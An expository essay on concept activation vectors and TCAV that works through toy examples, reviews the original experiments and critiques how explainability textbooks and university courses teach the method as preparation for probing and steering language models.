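# Concept activation vectors in interpretability textbooks, and whether they prepare students for probes and steering

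## Activations, directions and the three things done with them

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept a person has chosen, such as "striped". To find one, a researcher collects examples of the concept and of other things, runs both sets through the network, and fits a simple classifier that separates them by the internal values they produce. Kim, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the method at Google Brain in *TCAV* (2017). Their procedure, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), was meant to measure, for instance, how much stripes matter when an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra".

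Textbooks on explainable machine learning, the field that tries to give people reasons for a model's outputs, teach TCAV as a way to explain image classifiers. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, use two closely related methods on language models. Linear probes read information out of a model's internals, and steering vectors alter those internals while the model runs. Both methods have so much in common with TCAV that an instructor could reasonably treat the textbook chapter as preparation for them. How well does learning TCAV from a textbook prepare a student to understand probing and steering?

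### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation, and each number in it is one neuron's output.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes only zebras from trucks, and one of its later layers has just two neurons, so that every photograph becomes a pair of numbers there. A photograph of a zebra gives (3, 1) and a photograph of a plain white truck gives (1, 1). From this pair the network computes one raw score for each class, known as a logit:

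- zebra logit = 2 × (first number) + (second number) − 4
- truck logit = 3 × (second number) − 3

The zebra photograph gets a zebra logit of 3 and a truck logit of 0. The truck photograph gets −1 and 0. The network chooses the label with the higher logit, so it labels both photographs correctly. A standard formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities (about 95% zebra for the zebra photograph).

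The gradient of a logit is the list of rates at which the logit changes as each number in the activation changes. It is (2, 1) for the zebra logit and (0, 3) for the truck logit. These rates are the same for every photograph only because the toy logits are weighted sums. In a real network, several nonlinear layers usually lie between the activation and the output, so the gradient differs from one input to the next.

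Stripes are not one of the network's classes. Three photographs of striped things give activations of (3, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 0), and three of plain things give (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 0). A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Weights of (1, 0) and a threshold of 2 sort all six photographs correctly. On a graph, the boundary is a vertical line, and the weights form an arrow at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped side. This arrow is the CAV for "striped". The same principle applies to a layer with thousands of neurons, although the result can no longer be drawn.

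### Reading, testing and steering

With the arrow in hand a researcher can do three different things.

One of the three uses is probing, which means reading the concept off an activation. A new photograph gives the activation (3.5, 1). Its weighted sum is 3.5, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the photograph as striped. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the technique in language research, describes it with two functions. The original model *f* turns an input *x* into an output and produces a representation *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l*. The probing classifier *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to some property *z*. Training on the probing data changes *g* and leaves *f* frozen. The property can be unrelated to the model's task. In Belinkov's example, the model labels the sentiment of a text and the probe looks for parts of speech.

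TCAV uses the same arrow to measure how sensitive an output is to the concept. Moving the zebra photograph's activation slightly along the arrow, from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1), raises the zebra logit from 3 to 3.2 and leaves the truck logit at 0. So the probe can detect stripes in this layer whichever class is being studied, but only the zebra logit depends on them. TCAV repeats the calculation over many images of a class and reports the share whose logit for that class would rise.

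Steering changes the activation in order to change the output. Adding twice the arrow to the plain white truck's activation, (1, 1), gives (3, 1). This is the same activation the zebra photograph produces, so the label flips to "zebra". A network this small can't distinguish a striped truck from a zebra. The photograph and the network's weights are unchanged. The researcher chose the size of the push by hand, and with a push half as large the zebra logit would have reached only 1.

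The toy example makes the three uses look more alike than they are. Its logits are weighted sums, so the gradient predicts the effect of steering exactly. A rate of 2 per unit over 2 units gives the full rise from −1 to 3. With nonlinear layers downstream, the prediction is reliable only for small steps, and steering usually uses large ones. A large step can also produce an activation unlike any that a real input would cause, and a gradient measured at ordinary activations is little help in predicting how the model behaves there.

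Probing has a different weakness. Belinkov calls the separate training of the probe and the model a main limitation of the method. Once the researcher has stored the activations, the model's original task plays no part in training the probe, so high probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, stripes don't influence the truck logit, even though the probe's score is perfect.

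### One activation per image, one per token

In an image classifier, each layer gives one activation per image. When TCAV appeared, image classifiers were usually convolutional networks, whose layers are stacks of small grids. Kim and colleagues flatten each stack, so a layer of width *w*, height *h* and *c* channels becomes a single vector of *w* × *h* × *c* numbers. The researcher's main choice is then which layer to use.

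A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces an activation vector for every token. A 20-token sentence in a 32-layer model therefore gives 640 vectors. To find a direction for "this statement is true", researchers have to choose which layer and which tokens to use. In the usual design, the activation at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the end of a statement is the first place where the model could represent anything about the whole statement. Some researchers use the activation at one chosen token, and others use the activations at every token.

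Language models also differ from image classifiers in their outputs. A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary as a score for what might come next, then appends a token and runs again. TCAV needs a class whose score it can track. "Zebra" is a class in an image classifier, but "an honest answer" is not a class in a language model, because it is spread over many tokens and many different strings of tokens would count. A researcher can pick a stand-in, such as the logit of "yes" after a yes-or-no question, but students working with image classifiers never have to make that choice. If steering changes one token, the model generates every later token from a different text.

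### Why alignment researchers want to look inside

The case for working with activations begins with the fact that developers design a model's training process but don't need to understand the mechanisms behind the capabilities it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes this point at the start. The review has 29 authors, including Martin Wattenberg, who also co-wrote the TCAV paper. It lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour, and modifying a model's internal mechanisms to suit human needs. Probes are an obvious candidate for the first goal, and steering vectors for the second. A probe might reveal a problem even when the model's output is misleading, and a researcher who can find the relevant direction might be able to push against it without retraining the model.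 These are still mostly hopes, and Sharkey and colleagues judged in January 2025 that the field had considerable distance to cover on most of its goals.

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to require little or no expertise in machine learning, work on an existing model without modifying it, and let users test any concept by supplying examples. A doctor or a loan officer could in principle use it to examine a classifier. Safety monitoring is harder because the monitor has to keep working on inputs that nobody has labelled and that may look quite unlike the examples used to find the direction.

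Probing, TCAV and steering with a learned concept direction all assume that a researcher can propose a concept first and then look for whatever in the network corresponds to it. Sharkey and colleagues call this approach "concept-based interpretability". The alternative, reverse engineering, takes the network apart and then tries to work out what each part does. Its advantage is that a network may solve a problem in a way no person would think to propose. The review's example is a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a strategy based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only afterwards. Someone searching its activations for a carrying step would have been looking for the wrong thing. This objection to starting with a concept seems right, but it is weaker when the concept is one that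 humans specifically care about, such as whether a statement is false, because the researcher then has a reason to look for it whether or not it is a natural part of the network's own method.

### Probes came first

Probes came before TCAV, though a student who meets CAVs in a textbook and probes in a later course on language models could easily think the reverse. Belinkov traces probing in language research to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation network, to see how much syntax it had learned without having it built in.

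*Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2017; preprint 2016) is the reference point for probing image models. It compares probes to thermometers, since one can place them throughout a network and take a reading at each point. Training a probe sends no training signal back into the model, so the model doesn't change, and one can run it over the images once and save the activations. With ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second by running the network and about 6,000 by reading saved activations from disk.

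Each probe tried to predict the network's own class labels, rather than a concept like "striped", from one layer's activations. Its error therefore indicates how well a linear classifier could do if the network stopped at that layer. On ResNet-50, the probe's validation error (the share of wrong answers on images held back from training) was 0.99 at the input and fell to 0.31 at a late layer. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes gives an error of 0.999, so a linear classifier on raw pixels does barely better than chance.

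Despite that first number, the pixels contain all the information about the class that any later layer has, because every later layer computes its activation from them. The information in the pixels was in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use. Belinkov quotes researchers who took low probe accuracy to mean that a property is not represented, or at least not usefully represented. This example rules out the first inference but not the second.

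On Inception v3, another image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the classes became easier to separate at almost every step from early layers to late ones. Training rewards separable classes only at the last layer, which is itself a linear classifier. The steady improvement before that layer was a by-product, and they thought it deserved a deeper investigation. Some layers had as many as 426,320 numbers, too many for a practical probe, so they gave each probe a random 1,000. This kept a quarter of the activation in a layer of 4,000 numbers, but only about a quarter of one percent in the largest layer. They acknowledge this flaw, and part of the difference between layers may come from it.

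Their most practical experiment used probes to diagnose a faulty network. They built a deliberately bad network of 128 layers to recognise handwritten digits, too deep to train by ordinary means, and then added a shortcut past the first half, which allowed it to train. The loss fell with no sign of a problem, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half, even though its weights were not zero.

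Kim and colleagues published the first version of TCAV in November 2017, citing Alain and Bengio among their evidence that linear combinations of neurons carry meaningful information. They also trained a CAV at each layer and used the classifiers' accuracies to locate where the network separates a concept. This is a probe experiment, and they describe it as a generalisation of earlier work, including Alain and Bengio's. Alain and Bengio had used the network's own classes as labels, whereas TCAV let a user choose any concept after training, much as language researchers had already done with grammar. TCAV also added a test of whether a class score depends on the concept, which was new. Probing therefore came before TCAV, although a student may learn about TCAV first.

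TCAV's connection to steering differs between versions of the paper. In the 2017 version, Kim and colleagues tested a concept by adding the whole CAV to an image's activation, or subtracting it, then running the remaining layers and checking whether the probability of the class rose or fell. They called this "a bit ad-hoc", since the vector's length may depend on how one trains the classifier. As future work, they suggested adding multiples of a CAV while a network runs to adjust its results, perhaps to reduce a learned bias, which is effectively steering an image model. Their June 2018 revision replaced the addition with a gradient. This made the test cleaner, but it also means that a student who learns the revised form can compute every score without running the network on an altered activation.

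## How testing with concept activation vectors works and what its authors found

The revised form of TCAV, which uses the gradient, is the one in general use. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues presented it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* at a machine learning conference in July 2018. A user supplies a trained network, a layer, pictures that show the concept and pictures from the class in question, and gets one number between 0 and 1 for the whole class.

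### From pictures to a score

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The user collects photographs of striped things, which don't have to come from the network's training data, and usually the same number of random photographs. In their first round of experiments, Kim and colleagues used between 30 and 500 pictures per concept. The classifier learns to tell the striped photographs from the random ones. According to Martin (2019), whose Cambridge master's thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning* repeats much of the original work, it is not critical if a few striped objects turn up in the random set by accident.

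The user runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. According to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the original code uses a linear support vector machine by default, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. The CAV is the arrow at right angles to that boundary, as in the zebra-and-truck network.

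Kim and colleagues didn't claim to have discovered that directions carry meaning. They cite earlier work by Alain and Bengio, Szegedy and colleagues (2013), and Raghu and colleagues (2017). Domino's company blog post *Model interpretability with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors)* quotes Kim telling a conference that the idea of such a vector "is not new" (the post mentions the gender direction in word embeddings) and that CAVs are "just another way to retrieve that vector".

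The new part is what comes next. For a photograph *x*, write *f*ₗ(*x*) for its activation at layer *l*, *v* for the CAV, and *h* for the part of the network that turns an activation at that layer into the logit of the chosen class. The concept sensitivity *S* is a directional derivative, meaning the rate at which the logit changes as the activation starts to move along the CAV:

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*f*ₗ(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*ₗ(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*ₗ(*x*)) · *v*

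On the right, ∇*h* is the gradient of the logit, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The TCAV score then counts signs:

TCAV score = (number of images in the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and a CAV of (0.8, 0.6). The table shows made-up gradients for five zebra photographs. The gradient is different for each photograph, as it would be in a real network.

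| Zebra image | Gradient of zebra logit | *S* with CAV (0.8, 0.6) | *S* with CAV (0.6, 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | (−4, −2) | −4.4 | −4.0 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **0.6** |

With the first CAV, four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. Image 4 counts as much as image 1, although its sensitivity is 22 times smaller. Image 5's negative sensitivity outweighs the other four put together, so the average *S* is −0.16, and a small step along the CAV on all five images would lower their combined zebra logit. A user who saw only the score of 0.8 would conclude that stripes favour "zebra".

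The last column shows what might happen if the user drew a different random set and got a CAV about 16 degrees away from the first. Image 4's value falls from just above zero to just below it, so the score drops by 0.2.

One clear advantage of counting signs is that the score doesn't depend on the length of the CAV the classifier produces. Doubling that length doubles every *S* but changes no sign. Dependence on length had troubled Kim and colleagues in the 2017 version. They also say one could use a measure that takes the size of *S* into account.

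Some software reports both the sign-based score and the magnitude. Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for an open-source interpretability library, tests the concept of stripes on 50 zebra photographs, using integrated gradients instead of the plain gradient. In one middle layer, stripes got a perfect sign-based score of 1.0 with each of two random sets, but the magnitude was about twice as large with one set (2.20) as with the other (1.08). Part of that gap may only reflect the lengths of the two CAVs.

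### The significance test

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two picked at random. In the 2017 experiments, CAVs from random sets often scored quite high for "zebra". Kim and colleagues explain that some directions in a layer align closely with the zebra class, and a random direction will usually have a small component along them. A "lace-like" texture also scored high for zebras.

The 2018 paper deals with this by having the user train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new random set, which gives 500 TCAV scores. The user then runs a t-test to check whether their mean differs from 0.5, the value expected of a concept with no consistent effect. The test divides the distance between the mean and 0.5 by the standard error (the spread of the scores over the square root of the number of runs) and calculates how often chance alone would give a ratio at least that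 large. It is two-sided because a score well below 0.5 is also informative, since it means the concept tends to make the model less likely to predict the class. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, here two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

With 500 runs, the test is very sensitive. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.009, so the average is about 3.4 standard errors above 0.5 and passes comfortably. Passing therefore means that a concept's effect is consistent across random sets, but the effect may be small.

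A more awkward problem is that only the random set changes between runs. If a "concept" consists of 50 arbitrary photographs that happen to include more grassland than usual, all 500 CAVs will lean towards grass. The zebra scores will probably shift with them and move the mean away from 0.5, so a meaningless concept can pass the test. The 2017 version seems to have had a better control. Kim and colleagues made 50 to 100 CAVs for stripes and another group using random pictures for both sets, then compared the two groups' mean scores. This filtered out the lace-like texture.

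Captum's tutorial also compares some random sets with each other, which is a useful check. Its p-value for stripes is less useful than it looks, because it compares the scores for stripes with the scores for the random sets in the same pairs. The two scores in each pair mirror each other (0.98 for stripes, 0.02 for random) because they come from the same two-way classifier, so the test counts every run twice.

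Few users are likely to do 500 runs. The example call on the code page that Kim and colleagues maintain uses two random experiments. Wenkmann and Garreau found that using a bigger random set instead of more runs steadies the CAV but often leaves the score as variable as before, because the sensitivities of images like number 4 in the table keep crossing zero. Averaging over more runs reduces the variance in proportion to their number. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the yes-or-no count with a graded one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about half.

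### Comparing one concept with another

The user can train the classifier to separate one concept from another instead of from random photographs. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV. Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to have similar CAVs, and training one against the other leaves only what distinguishes them. The position of a picture's activation along the relative CAV shows which of the two concepts the picture resembles more. With several concepts, the user trains a CAV for each one, using its pictures as positive examples and pictures of all the others as negatives.

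A relative CAV instead compares one concept with another, and its score is easy to misread. Suppose that stripes have no effect on the zebra logit and that dots lower it by 1 per unit. The direction "stripes minus dots" then has a sensitivity of 0 − (−1) = 1, so stripes get a high score despite having no effect. Captum's tutorial tests striped, zigzagged and dotted against one another on zebras and finds stripes far ahead in all three layers it tries. It describes stripes as "an essential concept" for the prediction, but the comparison supports at most a ranking of the three concepts.

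### Checking what the direction picks out

Users label a CAV themselves, and the label could be wrong. Kim and colleagues checked by sorting photographs by their cosine similarity to a CAV, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Among corgi photographs, those most similar to the striped CAV contained striped objects, such as a tube or vertical blinds in the background. The least similar had checked or knitted patterns, because that CAV came from comparing stripes with those textures. In the 2018 paper, they also sorted striped pictures by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and pinstripes came first. They recommend sorting as a routine check on whether the example pictures used to make a CAV were good enough.

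Sorting images with a CAV shows that its direction follows something a person can see, but it doesn't involve the class logit. Martin found that a CAV for "banded" textures sorted zebra photographs remarkably well even though its TCAV score for "zebra" was 0, and took this to mean that banding played little part in the prediction. But Schnoor and colleagues point out that the score is 0 whether the sensitivities are all negative or all exactly zero, so banding could instead have counted against "zebra".

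Kim and colleagues also made pictures with DeepDream, which starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels, in this case to bring the image's activation closer to the CAV. Knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies are easy to recognise in the pictures made from their CAVs. Textures were clearest around one middle layer and harder to identify in later layers.

Colour CAVs produced pictures with assorted textures as well as the colour, and a zebra CAV produced what looked like water, trees and grass. Kim and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a bias from the backgrounds of its training photographs. This is plausible, but the zebra CAV was also trained on photographs of zebras, and a classifier can separate those from other pictures by the grass as well as by the stripes. The background may therefore have come from the concept examples, whether or not the network uses it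 to label zebras.

DeepDream yields no number, and Martin warns that someone who expects stripes is easily persuaded by anything stripy. The same warning applies to sorting.

Martin also brought back an operation that the 2018 revision had dropped, which adds multiples of a CAV to an activation and runs the rest of the network. Adding the striped CAV at a late layer made the network classify horse photographs as zebras, though some needed a much smaller multiple than others. Of 150 zebra photographs, 146 had a positive *S*. As the multiple grew, the zebra probability approached 1 on nearly all 150, including some on which it had first fallen. A photograph can therefore have a negative *S* even when adding a larger multiple of the same CAV greatly raises the probability. With a CAV for "sky", a large enough multiple made the network label any image as "ear", so what the direction means among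 ordinary photographs doesn't hold far away from them.

### Accuracy by layer

Users can learn something from the accuracy of the CAV classifiers before computing any gradients. Kim and colleagues measured it at each layer on held-out pictures, using one third as many as in the training set. Each classifier had to distinguish one concept from others in a group, such as striped from zigzagged and dotted. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people was lower in the early layers and rose in later ones. Measuring accuracy this way is already probing, so anyone who has reproduced the plot of these accuracies has run a set of linear probes, probably without having met the term.

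The colour result depends partly on the choice of pictures. Kim and colleagues generated 500 synthetic images by filling one colour channel with random values and leaving the others empty, so the average pixel would be enough to identify the colour. Martin used 50 photographs per colour in which only one object had to be that colour, and mean accuracy rarely exceeded 0.9 at any layer. Accuracy was higher for textures, and very high by a middle layer, while for scenes such as roads it started much lower and rose gradually. The broad pattern held, but the evidence that colour can be read at every layer is weaker for ordinary photographs than for coloured noise.

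As a check, Martin also trained classifiers to separate one random set of images from another, and they learned nothing meaningful. This check is useful because the first layer Martin tested has 313,600 numbers per image, and each classifier trained on fewer than 100 images. With so many more numbers than images, a linear classifier can nearly always separate its training examples, even if the labels are arbitrary, so only its accuracy on held-out images is informative.

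### What the scores turned up

The scores for ordinary classes mostly agreed with common sense. In the 2017 experiments, which still added the whole CAV, yellow influenced "cab" more than any other colour. "Arms" mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, although Kim and colleagues had only 30 pictures of arms, which they collected by hand. This result is consistent with earlier pictures of dumbbells made by a different method, DeepDream, which had shown an arm holding the weight.

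Other results surprised the researchers. The concept "baby" was important to the class "school bus", and "red" to "cucumber". In the photographs, they found children riding in or standing in front of buses, and cucumbers beside red vegetables. The 2018 paper also reports more troubling associations with gender and race. Martin cites its finding that the class "apron" was more sensitive to the concept of women than to that of men.

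These results are useful leads for someone auditing a dataset, but they are fairly weak evidence that TCAV works. A method that only detected which things tend to appear together in photographs would also produce the expected results, and a large collection of photographs can provide a plausible explanation for almost any unexpected one. None of these results comes from a case in which the right answer is known in advance.

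### A test with a known answer

Kim and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, printed a word on each as a caption, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different amounts of noise in the captions. (The paper defines its noise setting inconsistently: in one place a higher value means more captions that match the class, in another more that don't.) A network could learn to classify from the picture, the caption, or a mixture of the two.

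To find out which, they tested each network on images without captions. A network that stayed accurate must have been able to use the picture, while one whose accuracy collapsed had depended on the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for an "image" concept and a "caption" concept. The scores closely matched the approximate ground truth from the caption-free test for both classes that the paper plots, cab and cucumber. For "cab", the image concept mattered more than the caption concept in all four networks.

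This is the best evidence in the paper, because the experiment could have shown the scores to be wrong. But removing the captions shows only that the picture is enough for a correct answer, not that the network ignores a caption when there is one. The test therefore can't distinguish a network that uses both from one that uses only the picture. The concept was also unusually clear-cut, since a printed word either matches the class or doesn't, while concepts like "honesty" or "professional appearance" are much harder to define.

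### Fifty people and their saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also used the captioned networks to test saliency maps, the main rival method. A saliency map shades the pixels that most affect a class score, so a map for a network that relies on captions should highlight the caption. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person did six tasks, one for every combination of three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task they saw four images with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network on a 10-point scale.

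Participants using the maps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Fifty people did six tasks each, and the margin of error for about 300 judgements is more than five percentage points either way, so there's no sign that the maps helped. Participants were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

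The 52% result is about saliency maps alone. Nobody in the study saw a TCAV score, so it doesn't show that people understand TCAV better than saliency maps. Giving the scores to a second group would not have been much of a test either, because TCAV would have listed "image" and "caption" by name with a number beside each, and participants would only have had to pick the larger number. In ordinary use, the hard part is thinking to test for captions before any scores exist.

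### Grading retinal photographs

The last experiment applied TCAV to a network that grades photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). The concepts were signs doctors look for when diagnosing the disease, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment.

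At level 4, the concepts that doctors consider relevant had high TCAV scores and the others had lower ones. At level 1, however, aneurysms scored fairly high, although doctors treat them as a sign of level 2. The network also tended to grade level 1 eyes as level 2. After seeing these results, the doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at level 1.

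The link between the score and the grading error is weaker than it seems. A high score at level 1 means that moving towards "aneurysm" raises the level 1 logit, which by itself would make a grade of 1 more likely. This would help explain the errors only if the level 2 logit rose faster, and each TCAV score covers only one logit. Kim and colleagues could have computed the scores for the level 2 logit on the same level 1 photographs, or reduced the aneurysm direction in the activations and checked whether the grades improved. They did neither, so the case shows that a specialist found the scores intelligible and worth acting on, but not whether acting on them would have corrected the network.

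## What explainability textbooks and lecture notes teach about concepts

Christoph Molnar's free online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* has a guest chapter, *Detecting Concepts*, by Fangzhou Li of the University of California, Davis. Li starts with two weaknesses of the methods in the preceding chapters, which assign importance to input features. A single pixel means little to a person, and the number of features limits what such an explanation can express. Li defines a concept as any abstraction, such as a colour, an object or an idea.

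The chapter (number 29 in the current version) explains, in order, the CAV, the sensitivity of one image, the TCAV score and the significance test. It then covers a worked example, the method's strengths and limits, and three other methods in brief. Li explains that the sensitivity is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees. This is useful to learn before steering, because the same angle determines whether a small push along a vector raises or lowers a logit.

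### The zebra example

Li's example comes from the code page for TCAV. It tests the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" on the class "zebra", with 50 images in each set, 10 random sets and a significance threshold of 0.05. "Striped" and "zigzagged" pass, and "dotted" fails. Li advises readers to use more images and more random sets in their own work, and to try several layers. The description probably contains an error that a student would notice only when trying to reproduce the result. Li names the network as Inception V3 and the layer as "mixed4c", but in Kim and colleagues' plots that layer belongs to GoogLeNet, and the Inception V3 layers have names like "mixed_8".

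Li's significance test is better than the one in the 2018 paper. It compares a concept's scores with those from CAVs trained to separate two sets of random pictures, rather than with 0.5, much as Kim and colleagues did in 2017. But Li leaves out the Bonferroni correction on the grounds that the example has only a few random sets. The need for a correction depends on the number of concepts tested, which is three here. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would appear significant about 14% of the time.

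A TCAV score of 0.8 shows only that a tiny step along the stripes CAV would raise the zebra logit for 80% of the photographs. Li reads it more broadly, as meaning that stripes positively influence 80% of the zebra predictions. The score also can't show which of two concepts a classifier is more sensitive to, because it counts positive effects and ignores their size. Li nevertheless imagines TCAV showing that a classifier is more sensitive to dots than to stripes, and suggests adding striped zebras to the training data or removing dotted ones.

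### What the chapter leaves out

Li doesn't tell readers to measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures. Li also omits relative CAVs, sorting images by their similarity to a CAV, the word "probe", and the idea of adding a vector to an activation.

Li doesn't even call the classifier linear. Li describes a "binary classifier", suggests a support vector machine or logistic regression, and takes its coefficients as the CAV. Readers who know these methods will infer that the classifier is linear, but a support vector machine can also draw curved boundaries, which have no single perpendicular direction. The chapter therefore assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction without presenting this as an assumption.

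Leaving out held-out accuracy matters in practice because, with so few pictures and so many neurons, a classifier's success on the training examples is weak evidence that it can recognise stripes in a new picture. The significance test is then the student's only safeguard, and it checks only whether the class score responds consistently to the direction.

Li lists the cost of labelling as a limit of TCAV and warns that abstract concepts such as "happiness" need more data. More data may not be enough, because a thousand pictures of smiling people at parties wouldn't separate happiness from smiles and parties. (Researchers have since found directions for emotions in language models.) Li also writes that TCAV has relatively limited applications to text. That may be true of work that uses the name TCAV, but researchers had been training probes on text representations since 2015. A student who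 reads only this chapter could reasonably conclude that concept directions are mainly a tool for images.

### Are concepts easier to separate in deeper layers?

Li warns that TCAV might perform badly on shallow networks because concepts are more separable in deeper layers, citing Alain and Bengio's work on probes. But those probes predicted the network's own classes, which training directly pushes the last layer to make linearly separable. The classes may therefore become easier to separate in deeper layers for a reason that doesn't apply to a concept like "striped". Alain and Bengio note that probes can be fitted to other labels, but they used the class labels on both of their large networks.

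For concepts that aren't classes, the accuracy of CAV classifiers at each layer is better evidence, and it supports only half of the claim. The classifiers detected objects and people more accurately in deeper layers, but they could detect colours throughout the network in Kim and colleagues' test, and textures by a middle layer in Martin's. Depth seems to help most with concepts that resemble the classes.

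Some concepts may even become harder to read in later layers, since a layer can't recover information that an earlier one has discarded. For example, a network that separates zebras from trucks doesn't need information about the time of day and may discard it halfway through.

Li also applies a result about layers to whole networks. Alain and Bengio compared early and late layers of the same network, which is little evidence that a shallow network separates concepts worse than a deep one. Their smallest example, a handwritten-digit recogniser with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, suggests otherwise. Before any training, its randomly weighted layers already cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Digits are easy, so this doesn't show that shallow networks separate concepts well in general. But whether a network is too shallow clearly depends on the concept, and a user can check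 by measuring accuracy on held-out pictures.

### A textbook that explains the approximation

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) is a textbook based on a University of Tübingen course. Its long chapter on explainability includes TCAV among many explanation methods. The formulas match Li's, as do most of the listed strengths and limits, including the remark about shallow networks.

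Mucsányi and colleagues interpret the results more boldly than Li does. They take the high scores of red and green for "fire engine" as a sign of strong bias towards countries where fire engines have those colours. But Kim and colleagues label their plot of these scores "Relative TCAV", meaning each CAV came from a comparison with other concepts. Red could therefore score high partly because blue or yellow lowers the logit. Mucsányi and colleagues don't explain relative CAVs in their section on TCAV, so students can't spot this from the section alone.

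The book is more useful a few pages later, where it compares how different methods simplify a network. Mucsányi and colleagues split the network *f* into two parts, *f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* runs from the image to the chosen layer and *h* from there to the output. TCAV leaves *g* alone and replaces *h* with a linear approximation around the image's own activation *z* = *g*(*x*). For a small change δ in the activation,

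*h*(*z* + δ) ≈ *h*(*z*) + ∇*h*(*z*) · δ

The approximation is different for every image. Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish this from the scope of the explanation, which covers a whole class because TCAV counts the signs over many images. A student who understands this knows the main reason a large steering push can have effects the gradient didn't predict, although these sections don't mention steering.

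All of this concerns how the output depends on the activation, not whether a concept is a direction in the first place. The only material here on that second question is a brief warning that TCAV needs a layer that separates concepts well.

The same chapter also warns that an inaccurate explanation can make a model appear to decide as a person would. This risk extends beyond image classifiers to anyone who uses a probe to check whether a language model is honest.

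### Three university courses

In *Concept-based explanations*, from the University of Washington, Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) give the best short list of TCAV's weaknesses of the three courses: a single direction may not be able to represent a complex concept, sensitivity to small changes may not be meaningful, and the results depend on the layer. They also tell students that concepts "are not inherently explanations", and that one has to find a representation of the concept and then use it to explain the prediction. This distinction is very close to the one between probing and TCAV, although the word "probe" never appears in the CAV slides.

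They then cover StylEx, a 2021 method in which researchers train an image generator to explain an existing classifier without changing the classifier. The researchers use the generator to change one attribute of a face at a time and observe how the classifier's output changes. This is a real intervention, but it edits the image, and the classifier's activations change only as a result.

Ciravegna's *Concept-based Explainable AI* covers the subject in two lectures at the Politecnico di Torino. The first lecture quotes the broad definition of a concept from Molnar's book, then makes it more concrete by listing four types: attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples, typical training examples and pieces of text. Ciravegna also warns that methods applied after training can't guarantee that a network has learned a concept.

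In the second lecture, which covers TCAV, Ciravegna uses the term "linear probe", which neither textbook uses in its treatment of TCAV. The term appears beside the plot of CAV accuracy by layer, with two rules for reading the plot. High accuracy implies that the network has learned the concept, and low accuracy implies that the network doesn't use it to predict the class. Neither rule holds in general. Alain and Bengio's digit network gave probes with 2% error before any training. In an early layer of ResNet-50, a probe for the class was wrong 94% of the time, yet later layers computed the class from that layer's activations. The rule about low accuracy could do harm in safety work, where someone might take a deception probe's failure as evidence that deception plays no part in the output.

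The slides for the University of Würzburg's *Concept-based Explainable AI* cover statistics the most thoroughly. Nearly half of the 29 slides review logistic regression and hypothesis testing, including the default settings of a common software package, and this material would be equally useful for training probes. But the slides also describe the sensitivity *S* as how much an image activates the concept, and say the concept is active if *S* is above zero.

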